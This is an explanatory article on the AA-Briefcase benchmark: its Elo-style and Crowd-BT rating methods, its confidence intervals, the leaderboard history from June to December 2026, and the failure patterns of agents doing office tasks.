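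The last step is to combine the three ratings. Artificial Analysis says the headline figure "aggregates" them but doesn't give the weights. It might average the three ratings, or it might pool all the matches and fit a single rating to them. Pooling would still weight the grades, because the one with the most matches would have the most influence. That could easily be the rubric grade, since its matches are synthetic and take almost no effort to generate.

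The weights could affect the order near the top. A model with ratings of 1700 on the rubric, 1600 on analysis and 1400 on presentation would average 1567 if all three counted equally, and 1600 if the rubric counted for half and the other two for a quarter each. That 33-point difference is larger than the 30-point gap between first and third place in early December.

The combined rating also doesn't show how the gap between two models varies by grade. At launch, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation, so each had an expected win rate of about 50% against the other on that grade. If the combined rating is a plain average, Fable 5 must have led by an average of about 346 points across the other two grades, which corresponds to a win rate of 88%. Someone who cared mainly about correct analysis would have had a stronger reason to choose Fable 5 than the combined win rate of 79%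 suggests.

### Version 1.1 and judges who make mistakes

A plain Bradley-Terry fit treats every verdict as correct, so a loss lowers a model's rating even if the judge made a mistake. In version 1.1, from September or October 2026, Artificial Analysis began to allow for such mistakes with a method called Crowd-BT.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed the method for people who compare documents online for small payments. Some of these people work carefully, some click at random, and a few misunderstand the instructions and choose the worse document every time. The method gives each person a quality, written η (the Greek letter eta), which is the probability that the person's verdict agrees with the true result. For items with scores a and b, the probability that the person prefers the first is:

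η × e^a / (e^a + e^b) + (1 − η) × e^b / (e^a + e^b)

The two fractions are the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the first item or the second is better, with scores in units of about 174 Elo points. The judge picks the first item if it is better and the judge recognizes this, or if it is worse and the judge gets it wrong, so the formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. With a quality of 1, it reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. At 0.5 the verdicts are random and have no effect on the ratings, and at 0 they are always wrong, so the method reverses them.

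Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, and Fable 5's work is truly better than Opus 4.8's in 79% of matches. The judge would correctly pick Fable 5 in 71.1% of matches (0.9 × 0.79) and wrongly pick it in another 2.1% (0.1 × 0.21). Fable 5 would win about 73% of the verdicts, and a fit that doesn't correct for the judge's errors would produce a rating gap of about 175 points instead of 231.

The distortion grows with the gap:

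| True gap | True win rate | Win rate with a judge who is right 90% of the time | Gap in a plain fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 61% | 79 |
| 231 | 79% | 73% | 175 |
| 400 | 91% | 83% | 272 |
| 800 | 99% | 89% | 367 |

No model can win more than 90% of this judge's verdicts, however strong it is, so a plain fit of two models could never put them more than about 382 points apart. Crowd-BT reverses the calculation and converts 73% of the verdicts back to 231 points.

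The method that Artificial Analysis describes has the same parts as the original formula: two submissions, a fitted strength for each, and an annotator quality. Chen and colleagues estimate a separate quality for each judge, together with the scores, whereas Artificial Analysis fits the quality "per scope", meaning once for analysis and once for presentation, from past AA-Briefcase verdicts. It doesn't mention separate values for its Claude, GPT and Gemini judges, so the method apparently doesn't give a more careful judge more influence, which was a large part of the original formula's purpose.

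When all graders share one quality value, Crowd-BT mostly widens the gaps between models. This usually keeps the models in the same order, which explains why Artificial Analysis found that the scores shifted but the ranking largely stayed the same.

A few places in the ranking could still change, because the correction may widen gaps by different amounts for analysis and presentation. A model that wins 60% of verdicts leads by 70 points with no correction for judges' errors, by 89 points if the judges are right 90% of the time, and by 120 points if they are right 80% of the time. So if judges are less reliable on presentation, the correction widens the presentation gaps more, and presentation would then have more influence on the combined rating in a plain average. Giving the least reliable grade more influence seems slightly perverse, but the correction is sound if the estimates of the judges'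 reliability are accurate.

Artificial Analysis makes no such correction for the rubric, because it decides the winner of a synthetic match by comparing results instead of asking a judge. But language models have already graded each submission as passing or failing each check, and their mistakes carry over into the synthetic matches.

### Does Crowd-BT suit language models?

Crowd-BT assumes that a judge is as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as a close one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that this describes language models poorly, because they rarely prefer a clearly worse answer but differ in how well they notice small differences in quality. In their alternative, a weaker judge makes most of its mistakes on close cases and very few on obvious ones.

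Both theories can be set up so that a true gap of 231 points produces a win rate of 73%, but for a gap of 800 points, Crowd-BT predicts that the weaker model wins about 11% of the verdicts, while the alternative predicts about 3%. Artificial Analysis could check which is closer by counting how often the weakest models beat the strongest. If the alternative is right, Crowd-BT could overstate the largest gaps, though this would probably have little effect on the order at the top.

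Crowd-BT also doesn't correct for a bias towards one kind of submission. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that the method can only treat a biased judge as a random one. If a judge always prefers the document on the left, Crowd-BT estimates that judge's quality at about 0.5 and ignores its verdicts. It would mistake a milder preference, such as one for long reports, partly for random error and partly for real quality in the submissions.

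### Why June and December ratings don't share a scale

Artificial Analysis made three changes in the autumn. On 4 September it improved how it samples the comparisons and re-anchored the scale, to make ratings more stable as new models join. Later that month it replaced the judges. The last change was version 1.1, which introduced Crowd-BT.

Together, these changes lowered Claude Opus 5's rating at max effort from 1720 in July to 1653 in early December, although the model was the same. Crowd-BT is unlikely to have caused the fall, because it widens the gaps between ratings while GPT-5.5 at medium effort stays at 1000, which by itself should raise a strong model's rating. The new anchoring, sampling or judges probably lowered the rating by more than Crowd-BT raised it, but Artificial Analysis doesn't give ratings from before and after each change, so their effects can't be separated.

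Ratings from June and December therefore can't be compared directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811 in early December, 224 points above Fable 5's launch rating. If both ratings were on the same scale, that gap would mean a 78% win rate against Fable 5. The real figure could be higher, since Opus 5's rating was 67 points lower on the December scale, but one model is too little evidence to convert between the scales.

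### What the confidence intervals cover

Artificial Analysis prints a confidence interval next to each rating, a range meant to show how precise it is. Three of the top entries in early December were:

| Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1811 | 1802 to 1821 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1796 | 1786 to 1807 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1781 | 1770 to 1792 |

The intervals of the top two models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, overlap, so their order is uncertain. Even if the 15-point gap is real, Sonnet 5.5 would win only 52% of their matches. Its lead over Fable 5.2 looks more certain, but only if the intervals include all the important sources of error.

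The company doesn't explain how it calculates these intervals. They are slightly uneven (9 points down and 10 up for Sonnet 5.5), which often happens with a method called the bootstrap. Scale AI uses this method for its own model rankings. It draws a random sample from its existing comparisons, refits the ratings, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

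The uncertainty a bootstrap measures depends on whether it resamples verdicts or tasks. Resampling individual verdicts mainly shows the effect of judging noise, such as a judge picking the wrong side in a close match. Resampling whole tasks also shows how much the rating depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. The difference matters here because each model attempts each task only once, and the same submission appears in many matches.

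By a rough calculation, a model that wins half its matches would need about 4,600 independent matches to estimate its rating to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Each model has only 91 submissions, so each submission would have to appear in about 50 matches, and those matches are not independent. If an agent breaks a formula in a workbook just before submitting it, that workbook may lose most of its 50 matches, even though another run might have produced a sound one.

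The remaining uncertainty could be several times larger than the printed intervals. Suppose a model's share of wins varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, partly because the model is better at some tasks and partly because of luck in each run. Even with unlimited comparisons by perfect judges, its rating would still be uncertain by about 36 points either way. The real variation may be smaller. Artificial Analysis could measure the part due to luck by running a few models several times, as it does on most of the other tests in its Intelligence Index.

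The company's results on a similar test also suggest some caution about AA-Briefcase's intervals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists intervals of 18 to 27 points either way for its top 15 entries, compared with 7 to 12 on AA-Briefcase, even though GDPval-AA has 220 tasks and AA-Briefcase has 91. For GDPval-AA, the company uses the "sandwich estimator", a formula for uncertainty that remains reasonable when the fitted model is not exactly right. AA-Briefcase's intervals may be narrower because it has three grades per submission, and therefore more matches. They may also leave out some of the variation between tasks and runs.

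Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction. Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal reliability, then calculated 95% intervals with a fit that treated the judges as equally reliable. The intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and that share fell as they added comparisons, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A shared preference among AA-Briefcase's judges could also produce narrow intervals around the wrong rating.

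The tasks also come from only four projects, so a model that happens to be good at banking operations could gain on every task in the banking project at once. The intervals may describe performance on these four projects reasonably well, but four is a very small sample of office work, and no calculation can correct for that.

### How the rating enters the Intelligence Index

AA-Briefcase kept its 15% weight in the Intelligence Index when the company rebuilt the index in October, and no test now has a larger weight.

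Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 for the index by subtracting 500 and dividing the result by 2000. Ratings below 500 count as 0, and ratings above 2500 count as 1. Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 becomes a score of 0.656, and 15% of that is about 9.8 points on the index's 100-point scale.

A difference of 100 Elo points changes the score by 0.05 and the index by 0.75 points. The 30 Elo points between first and third place in December change the index by only 0.225 points, so small leads on AA-Briefcase hardly affect it. A gap of 231 Elo points would change the index by about 1.7 points.

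When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the rating it uses for that model in the index. Ratings on the live page can still change as new models bring new matches, and without the freeze, a model's index score could change months after its release. The drawback is that two models with close ratings may be in one order on the live page and the opposite order in the frozen ratings.

The conversion can also mislead readers about how well a model did. Fable 5's launch rating of 1587 would convert to 54%. The same index includes tests where 54% means that a model solved about half the problems, but Fable 5 met every rubric check on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks.

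### Why a high rating doesn't mean good work

If every model's submissions became worse by the same amount, the winners and the ratings would stay the same. Even the 31 tasks on which no model at launch passed more than half of the checks can have winners. A submission that passes four of 16 checks beats one that passes three, and this counts like any other win in the fit.

A ranking can put models in the right order without showing how good they are. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested how well pairwise comparisons rank models, using five benchmarks with known answers. They had a fairly weak language model compare pairs of answers without seeing the correct ones, then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to its verdicts. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, a test of factual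 questions called SimpleQA, the figure was 20%, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong instead.

These results are encouraging for AA-Briefcase, where the judges may be weaker than the models they compare. But most of the questions had short answers, and the researchers left out models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though they found this had only a limited effect. The ratings also showed only which model was more accurate, not whether it was right 90% of the time or 30%.

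Work by human professionals would give the scale a more useful reference point. In June, Artificial Analysis set human experts' performance at 1000 on GDPval-AA, so a rating above 1000 meant judges preferred the model's work to the experts' more often than not. It has since anchored that scale to a DeepSeek model. AA-Briefcase has no published human rating, so even the top rating in the December ranking, 1811, doesn't show whether a manager would prefer the model's work to a competent analyst's.

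## Who has led the ranking since June 2026

An Anthropic model ranked first in every AA-Briefcase ranking that Artificial Analysis reported between June and early December 2026. At least four different Anthropic models held first place in that period, and the company's lead over the nearest rival developer ranged from about 30 points to more than 300.

### The first ranking

The table shows the top four models at launch and three selected from further down. The figures for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (xhigh) date from 24 June, six days after the launch.

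| Model | Developer | Rating, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1587 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Anthropic | About 1356 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | 1261 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 1159 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 1116 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | OpenAI | 1000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | About 867 |

Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, and tied with Opus 4.8 for the lead on presentation. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) puts Fable 5's rubric pass rate at 56%. The model passed every check on only 3% of tasks.

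The two open-weight models near the top, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, did better than their scores on the general Intelligence Index would predict. GLM-5.2 was about 100 points above OpenAI's best entry, enough to win 64% of matches between the two. MiniMax-M3 was a little below that entry but well above GPT-5.5 at medium effort.

Google had the opposite result with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 867, which means it would lose roughly four out of five matches to MiniMax-M3. Someone who relied on the general index in June to choose a model for long office projects could have chosen badly.

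### Fable 5's suspension

Claude Fable 5 ranked first when AA-Briefcase came out, but nobody could use the model that day. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using it, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

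Artificial Analysis still had results because it had received the model before its public release. It presumably ran the AA-Briefcase tasks before 12 June and kept the scores in the ranking. On 24 June, it described Opus 4.8 as the highest-scoring available model. Opus 4.8 scored about 230 points below the top of the ranking.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter that more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. AA-Briefcase agents write code throughout a task, so requests might have gone to Opus 4.8 a little more often in July than in the June test. Fable 5's rating was almost the same in July, at 1574, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether it reran the tasks.

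### The challengers in July

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took second place on 9 July. It had the highest presentation rating of any model, and Artificial Analysis called its documents the most visually attractive. But it passed only 42% of the rubric checks, 14 percentage points less than Fable 5, and its analysis rating was 172 points lower.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 moved into second place about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives these ratings for 21 July, along with the results on individual grades:

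| Model | Overall rating | Rubric pass rate | Analysis rating | Presentation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 56% | 1744 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 51% | 1754 | 1471 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 1501 | 41.8% | Not given | 1660 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (max) | 1388 | 42.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 1347 | Not given | Not given | 1492 |

Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on analysis and was not far behind on the rubric. Its weakness was presentation, where it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 189 points. A manager who planned to rewrite the slides anyway would have had good reason to prefer Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, though Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task.

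Kimi K3 also rated far higher than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, which rated 816. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, only one point above Opus 4.8, but it leads Opus 4.8 by 196 points on AA-Briefcase, which corresponds to winning about three matches in four. As with GLM-5.2 in June, the Intelligence Index score was a poor predictor of the AA-Briefcase result.

Fable 5 held first place for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that the new model rated 1720, 146 points above Fable 5. The improvement came mainly from its rubric and analysis scores. Its analysis rating was 2016, nearly 300 points above Fable 5's, but its presentation rating of 1628 was still about 40 below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

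Opus 5 took the first three places, each at a different effort setting. Artificial Analysis also rated it 1470 at medium effort and 1223 at low effort, just behind GLM-5.2. The gap of almost 500 points between max and low is more than twice Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 at launch. A company that runs the top-ranked model at low effort could easily get worse work than from a cheaper model at max.

### The lead changes again in September

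Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its rating was 1694 and Opus 5's was 1685, which Artificial Analysis treated as a tie. Fable 5.1 did better on the rubric and on analysis (2025 against 1980), while Opus 5 did better on presentation (1572 against 1495). Which model is better for office work depends on whether the user cares more about the analysis or the look of the document.

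By 1 September Opus 5 had dropped 35 points, about half of its total fall between July and December. Artificial Analysis had not yet announced the autumn's changes to its rating method, so those changes can't explain the whole fall unless the company was already using some of them. Fable 5 was at 1572, only two points lower than in July, so the scale as a whole had not moved much either. More likely, Opus 5 had been compared with new models and done slightly worse against them than its first rating predicted.

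Two more Anthropic models arrived that month, and Artificial Analysis published articles on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Opus 5.5 probably took first place immediately, since it rates 127 points above Fable 5.1 on the December scale. Sonnet 5.5 may have passed it within a week, but their ratings are very close.

### The ranking in early December

Sonnet 5.5 led in early December, narrowly ahead of Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. This is somewhat surprising, because Fable 5.2 was the newest of the three and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as the company's most capable model, built for the hardest technical work. Office projects may not depend much on the abilities that distinguish it.

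Anthropic's dominance looks greater than it is because the ranking lists each effort setting separately. The company has ten of the top 15 entries, but these come from only five models, and the first six places belong to just three. The other five entries are all different models:

| Place | Model | Developer | Rating | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | Meta | 1729 | October |
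| 8 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | Google | 1697 | November |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1685 | November |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1672 | October |
| 14 | Muse Wonder (max) | Meta | 1659 | October |

If each model counted only once, at its best setting, Muse Wonder Full would be fourth and Gemini 4 Neon fifth, so Google has recovered well from its poor start in June. The order further down is much less certain. Only 16 points separate ninth place from 13th, and all five intervals overlap, so there is little reason to prefer Qwen4 Max to Kimi K3.1 Pro based on these ratings.

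Other developers have also moved closer to Anthropic since launch, though not steadily. The scale has changed, but comparing models within each ranking largely avoids this problem.

| Date | Anthropic's best model | Best model from another developer | Gap | Expected win rate for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, 1587 | GLM-5.2, 1261 | 326 | 87% |
| 21 July | Claude Fable 5, 1574 | Kimi K3, 1543 | 31 | 54% |
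| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, 1720 | Kimi K3, 1543 | 177 | 73% |
| Early December | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 | Muse Wonder Full, 1729 | 82 | 62% |

Anthropic's lead almost disappeared in July, but the company widened it again three days later by releasing Opus 5. The rankings just before and just after that release give very different impressions of how far ahead Anthropic was.

### Where Fable 5 would stand now

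Fable 5 isn't among the top 15 entries in December, so if Artificial Analysis still includes it, its rating under version 1.1 must be below 1653. The company now marks Fable 5 as superseded, and its Portuguese-language page for the model, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, recommends Fable 5.1 as an alternative.

A better estimate starts from September, when Fable 5 was 122 points below Fable 5.1 and 113 below Opus 5. In December those two models had ratings of 1669 and 1653. If the gaps stayed the same, Fable 5 would now rate between 1540 and 1547. Its real rating could be somewhat lower, because the new method tends to widen gaps.

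On this estimate, Sonnet 5.5 is about 270 points ahead of Fable 5 and would win about 83% of their matches. At launch, Fable 5 had a smaller lead over the runner-up, Opus 4.8, of 231 points and an expected win rate of 79%. Anthropic had Sonnet 5.5 within four months of releasing Fable 5.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked the new GPT-6 Astra behind only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 next. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put it about 90 points above the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rubric and analysis grades were significantly higher than Sol's, but its presentation grade was lower, and Sol still led every model on presentation.

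By December, newer models had moved ahead and no OpenAI model was in the top 15. Even OpenAI's later releases were outside it, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis reported in November as second on the whole Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase is part of that index, so GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly has a rating, which must be below 1653 because the model is not in the top 15. That would give it at most about 8.6 points from AA-Briefcase, compared with 9.8 for Sonnet 5.5. It evidently made up the difference on other tests.

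OpenAI's models may do less work per task. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's other test of office work, GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It also rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Less work can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's score on AA-Briefcase improved with GPT-6 Astra. But a model that stops early has fewer chances to find a conflicting source or repair a slide, and OpenAI may have accepted that to lower costs.

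### What "Default Fallback" means

Nearly all the Claude entries in the December table have "Default Fallback" after the effort setting. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes block requests to these models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that when this happened to a tester using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the tester got a refusal and could either send the request to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure.

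The article describes this as a choice between a "pure" test of Fable 5's own ability and a "practical" test that includes refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis runs the practical test, which is more useful to buyers because it is closer to what a customer gets, but less useful to researchers who want to know what one particular model can do.

Artificial Analysis labelled the original Fable 5 "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which named the replacement model. "Default Fallback" means Anthropic's servers select the replacement. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reports that the replacement was either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

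The effect on Fable 5's rating was probably small. The model fell back to Opus 4.8 on 2% of GDPval-AA tasks and roughly 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index. The rate on AA-Briefcase was probably closer to 2%, because that benchmark also consists of office work, which a filter should rarely flag as dangerous. If Opus 4.8 did 2% of the tasks from start to finish, Fable 5's win rate against an equally good opponent would drop from 50% to 49.4%, lowering its rating by about 4 points. At 8%, its rating would drop by about 16 points.

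Neither figure matters much beside a lead of 231 points. But in December each of the top three models is only 15 points ahead of the next, so differences in how often they fall back could affect their order.

### Ratings on release day

Developers give Artificial Analysis early access to their models, so it can publish an AA-Briefcase rating at about the same time as a model's release, as it did for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was released nine days before AA-Briefcase, so on its release day Artificial Analysis reported its GDPval-AA rating of 1932 instead.

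A single release can supply several flattering numbers, which can be misleading when read alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best presentation rating of any model but failed 58% of the rubric checks. GPT-6 Astra scored 90 points higher than OpenAI's previous model but was behind two Anthropic models.

An announcement that quotes a rating should also give its date and effort setting. Comparing a new model's December rating with Opus 5's July rating would understate the developer's progress, while comparing it with Opus 5's rating at low effort could make the new model's lead look enormous.

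## What the models got wrong, and what the better ones did differently

The rubric is the only part of AA-Briefcase that measures work against a fixed standard, so it is the best measure of how much the models got right. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 passed every check on 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

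Fable 5's overall result looks much better. It passed 56% of the checks, according to the figures that the company gave in July.

### Why 3% sounds worse than it is

A task can have a dozen or more checks, and a model that fails one can't get a perfect score. The public due diligence project lists 63 checks across four tasks, including the criteria for the two comparisons. Its market overview has 11 pass-or-fail checks, and its market-size spreadsheet has 12. If the other two tasks also have one criterion for each comparison, the project has 55 pass-or-fail checks, or about 14 per task.

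Suppose a model has a 78% chance of passing each of a task's 14 checks, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 14 is 0.78^14, or about 3%. A model that passes 78% of its checks could therefore have the same share of perfect tasks as Fable 5.

Fable 5 passed fewer checks than this imaginary model. At 56% per check, it would have had a perfect score on only 0.03% of tasks, so most likely none of the 91. Its actual total was about three, probably because some tasks were much easier for it than others. The table shows how much the spread of difficulty matters, again assuming 14 checks per task.

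| Assumed chance of passing each check | Average pass rate | Tasks with at least 12 of 14 | Tasks with all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% on every task | 78% | 38% | 3% |
| 56% on every task | 56% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 82% on half the tasks, 30% on the rest | 56% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the rest | 60% | 42% | 11% |

The split between 82% and 30% matches both of Fable 5's real figures, though other patterns could too, and the private tasks may have more or fewer checks. But a wide spread of difficulty also fits the 31 tasks on which every model did badly. If Fable 5 averaged 30% on those and each task counts equally, it must have averaged about 69% on the other 60.

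In that case, many of its submissions may have been nearly complete. Artificial Analysis also charts the share of tasks on which each model passed at least 80% of the checks. The chart omits models that never reached that level.

In the last row of the table, going from 82% to 90% on the easier half adds only four points to the average but nearly quadruples the number of perfect tasks. The June figure is therefore a poor guide to newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have since done better on the rubric, but Artificial Analysis' July and September articles don't give a percentage.

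Artificial Analysis compares rubric pass rates by file type on its live page. But it scales the results against the best and worst models for each type, so a model could come first on spreadsheets and still fail most of the checks.

The 3% is also imprecise because it comes from about three successes, with each task run once. By the usual statistical methods, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

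### When an office needs every check

The Decoder summed up the launch by writing that even the best model "fails at realistic knowledge work". That is fair if the user needs entirely correct work but too sweeping if they want a draft, because it makes no distinction between a report with one mistake and no report at all.

A model can fail a check over a mistake that is trivial to fix. One check in the public project requires the market overview to use American spelling and to contain no recommendation. A British spelling would fail the check, though it would take seconds to correct. Advice to buy Aurora would fail the same check, and it would also break one of Halberd's firmest rules.

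A wrong number in the market-size spreadsheet could do more damage, because Halberd's team plans to keep using and updating the spreadsheet. If the estimate of the national flock is wrong, every later forecast that uses it will be wrong too.

The value of partly correct work depends largely on how hard the mistakes are to find. An analyst who knows the files could correct a flawed draft quickly, but a manager who has never seen them might have to search hundreds of documents and lose most of the time the agent saved.

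The strict standard suits legal work because a contract with one missing clause may fail to protect the client at all. Artificial Analysis used the share of tasks with every criterion met as the main score in the original version of Harvey LAB-AA, to reflect what clients expect of professional legal documents.

Separating serious mistakes from minor ones would make more sense for most office work. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work across business apps. An agent that breaks a "guardrail" gets nothing for the task, and otherwise it gets credit for the share of objectives it completed. Under a similar rule for the market overview, an agent could lose all credit for recommending the purchase but only a little for using British spelling.

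It would be just as misleading to treat 56% as a comfortable pass. On a task with 14 checks, it leaves about six failures.

### A check that rejects correct arithmetic

Some failures may be due to the rubric. In the market-size spreadsheet, the agent has to work out what shops pay for eggs from the shelf price. Halberd's standards put the retailer's gross margin at 25% to 35% of the shelf price. They also give the equivalent rule of dividing the shelf price by 1.33 to 1.54.

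Subtracting a margin of 25% to 35% from the shelf price gives the same answer as dividing by the matching factor. If a dozen eggs sell for NZ$8.00 and the margin is 30%, subtracting 30% gives NZ$5.60, and so does dividing by the matching factor, about 1.43. But the rubric accepts the division and fails an agent that subtracts, on the grounds that subtracting gives the wrong figure.

A judge that followed the criteria literally would fail a correct spreadsheet. One faulty check in the public project doesn't show how common such faults are in the private ones. But a single check that rejects an equivalent method is enough to deny an agent a perfect score on a task, so bad checks can distort the 3% more than the 56%.

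### How the failures change as models improve

Artificial Analysis sorted the failures by type and found that weaker models most often missed relevant files, submitted unusable documents, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often produced a usable document that left out some requirements. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common at every level of ability.

The public project has examples of how a weaker model can fail. It includes sample submissions from six models, and o3, the oldest OpenAI model among them, produced no market overview. One source file is a scanned brief about Aurora whose pages are images, so an ordinary text search won't find anything in it. The agent has to notice the file and then either look at it or run a program that extracts the text.

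A stronger model might read everything and still miss a rule about wording. The market overview has to use New Zealand's official names for hen housing systems. An agent with good general knowledge of egg farming might write "enriched cage" where the official term is "colony", which would look fine to most readers but fail the check.

This makes the better models' mistakes harder to catch. A missing file is obvious, but a reviewer can only notice a missing requirement if they already know about it. The Decoder describes the stronger models as failing "more quietly" and attributes their omissions to details spread over several sources. That explanation is slightly too narrow, because Artificial Analysis also counts missed requirements that were stated in the task itself.

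The results show what share of each group's failures belongs to each type, not how many failures there were. Suppose a weak model fails 90 of 100 checks and 40% of its failures are missed requirements, while a strong model fails 44 and the share is 60%. The strong model has missed fewer requirements, about 26 compared with 36, but they make up a larger share of its failures because it has far fewer failures of other types. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain who or what assigned each failure to a type, which matters because the types overlap. For example, an agent that never opened the standards document has missed both a file and a requirement.

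### The effect of needing more files

Models did worse on checks that required information from more files. To measure this, Artificial Analysis divided the models into three tiers by their overall rubric pass rate:

| Tier | Overall rubric pass rate |
|---|---|
| High intelligence | 30% or more |
| Moderate intelligence | 15% to 30% |
| Low intelligence | Below 15% |

The tier names are a little grand, since they are based only on how the models did on this benchmark. A model could fail 70% of the checks and still be in the top tier.

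In the top tier, the average pass rate fell from about 55% on checks that needed only the prompt to about 40% on checks that needed five or more files. The weaker tiers fell further. The top tier's drop is about what would happen if each extra file lowered the pass rate by a relative 6% (0.55 × 0.94^5 is roughly 0.40).

Even when the prompt contained everything they needed, the top models failed about 45% of the checks, which is arguably more surprising than the drop. If the two groups of checks were otherwise equally hard, removing the need to search through files would cut the failure rate only from 60% to 45%, leaving three quarters of the failures.

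Part of the 15-point drop may come from the number of conditions in each check, though, rather than the number of files. Checks that draw on many files also tend to have more conditions. For example, the check on Aurora's market position needs at least seven files, and the agent must get the company's share, rank and private status right and use the corrected source for the share. That would be harder than copying a single date even if all the evidence were on one page.

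Even in the easier public project, checks normally require several files. Four of the 11 pass-or-fail checks on the market overview require at least five, and a model can't pass any of the 11 from the prompt alone.

A simple experiment could show whether agents struggle more to find the evidence or to use it. Each agent would do a task twice, once as usual and once with a list of the files it needs. If the list raised the pass rate on five-file checks from 40% to 55%, the main problem would be finding the files. If it made little difference, the agent would be finding the files but misusing their contents. The public project's grading files already support a "hinted" mode for confirming that the tasks are fair, which presumably works similarly. Comparing hinted and ordinary runs on the private tasks would also show whether the 31 hardest are fair.

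### Looking at the finished work

The models with the best presentation ratings at launch looked at images of their files far more often than the others did. Artificial Analysis gives these averages:

| Model | Image views per task, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | About 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | About 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | About 0.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview looked at an image about once every ten tasks, so it must have submitted most of its slides and documents without seeing them.

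Artificial Analysis sorts tool calls into exploring folders, reading files, writing files, running calculations, viewing images, and everything else. MiniMax's models often viewed images, while Google's relied more on calculations, with about 60 calls per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 43 for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

Looking should help because a spreadsheet can look wrong even when the code that builds it is right. For example, Excel shows "###" instead of a number when the column is too narrow. A program that reads the cell still gets the correct number, so the agent may not notice the problem until it turns the sheet into an image. The public project fails a workbook with this fault, so looking could improve the rubric score as well as the presentation.

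Artificial Analysis bases its conclusion that visual review improves presentation on a correlation across models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are strong models that differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in many other ways. They may design better slides to begin with, and Anthropic may also have trained them to check their work. Fable 5 reviewed its work visually nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 but only tied with it on presentation, so more reviews may add little beyond some point.

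The counts are also an imperfect measure of checking, because an agent can use the same tool to read a scanned source document, as it might with the brief about Aurora. A model that makes messy slides also has more to repair and may need to look at them more often, which would make looking seem less useful than it is. The comparison also omits models that can't view images or never did. A text-only model that produced attractive documents would be evidence that looking isn't essential.

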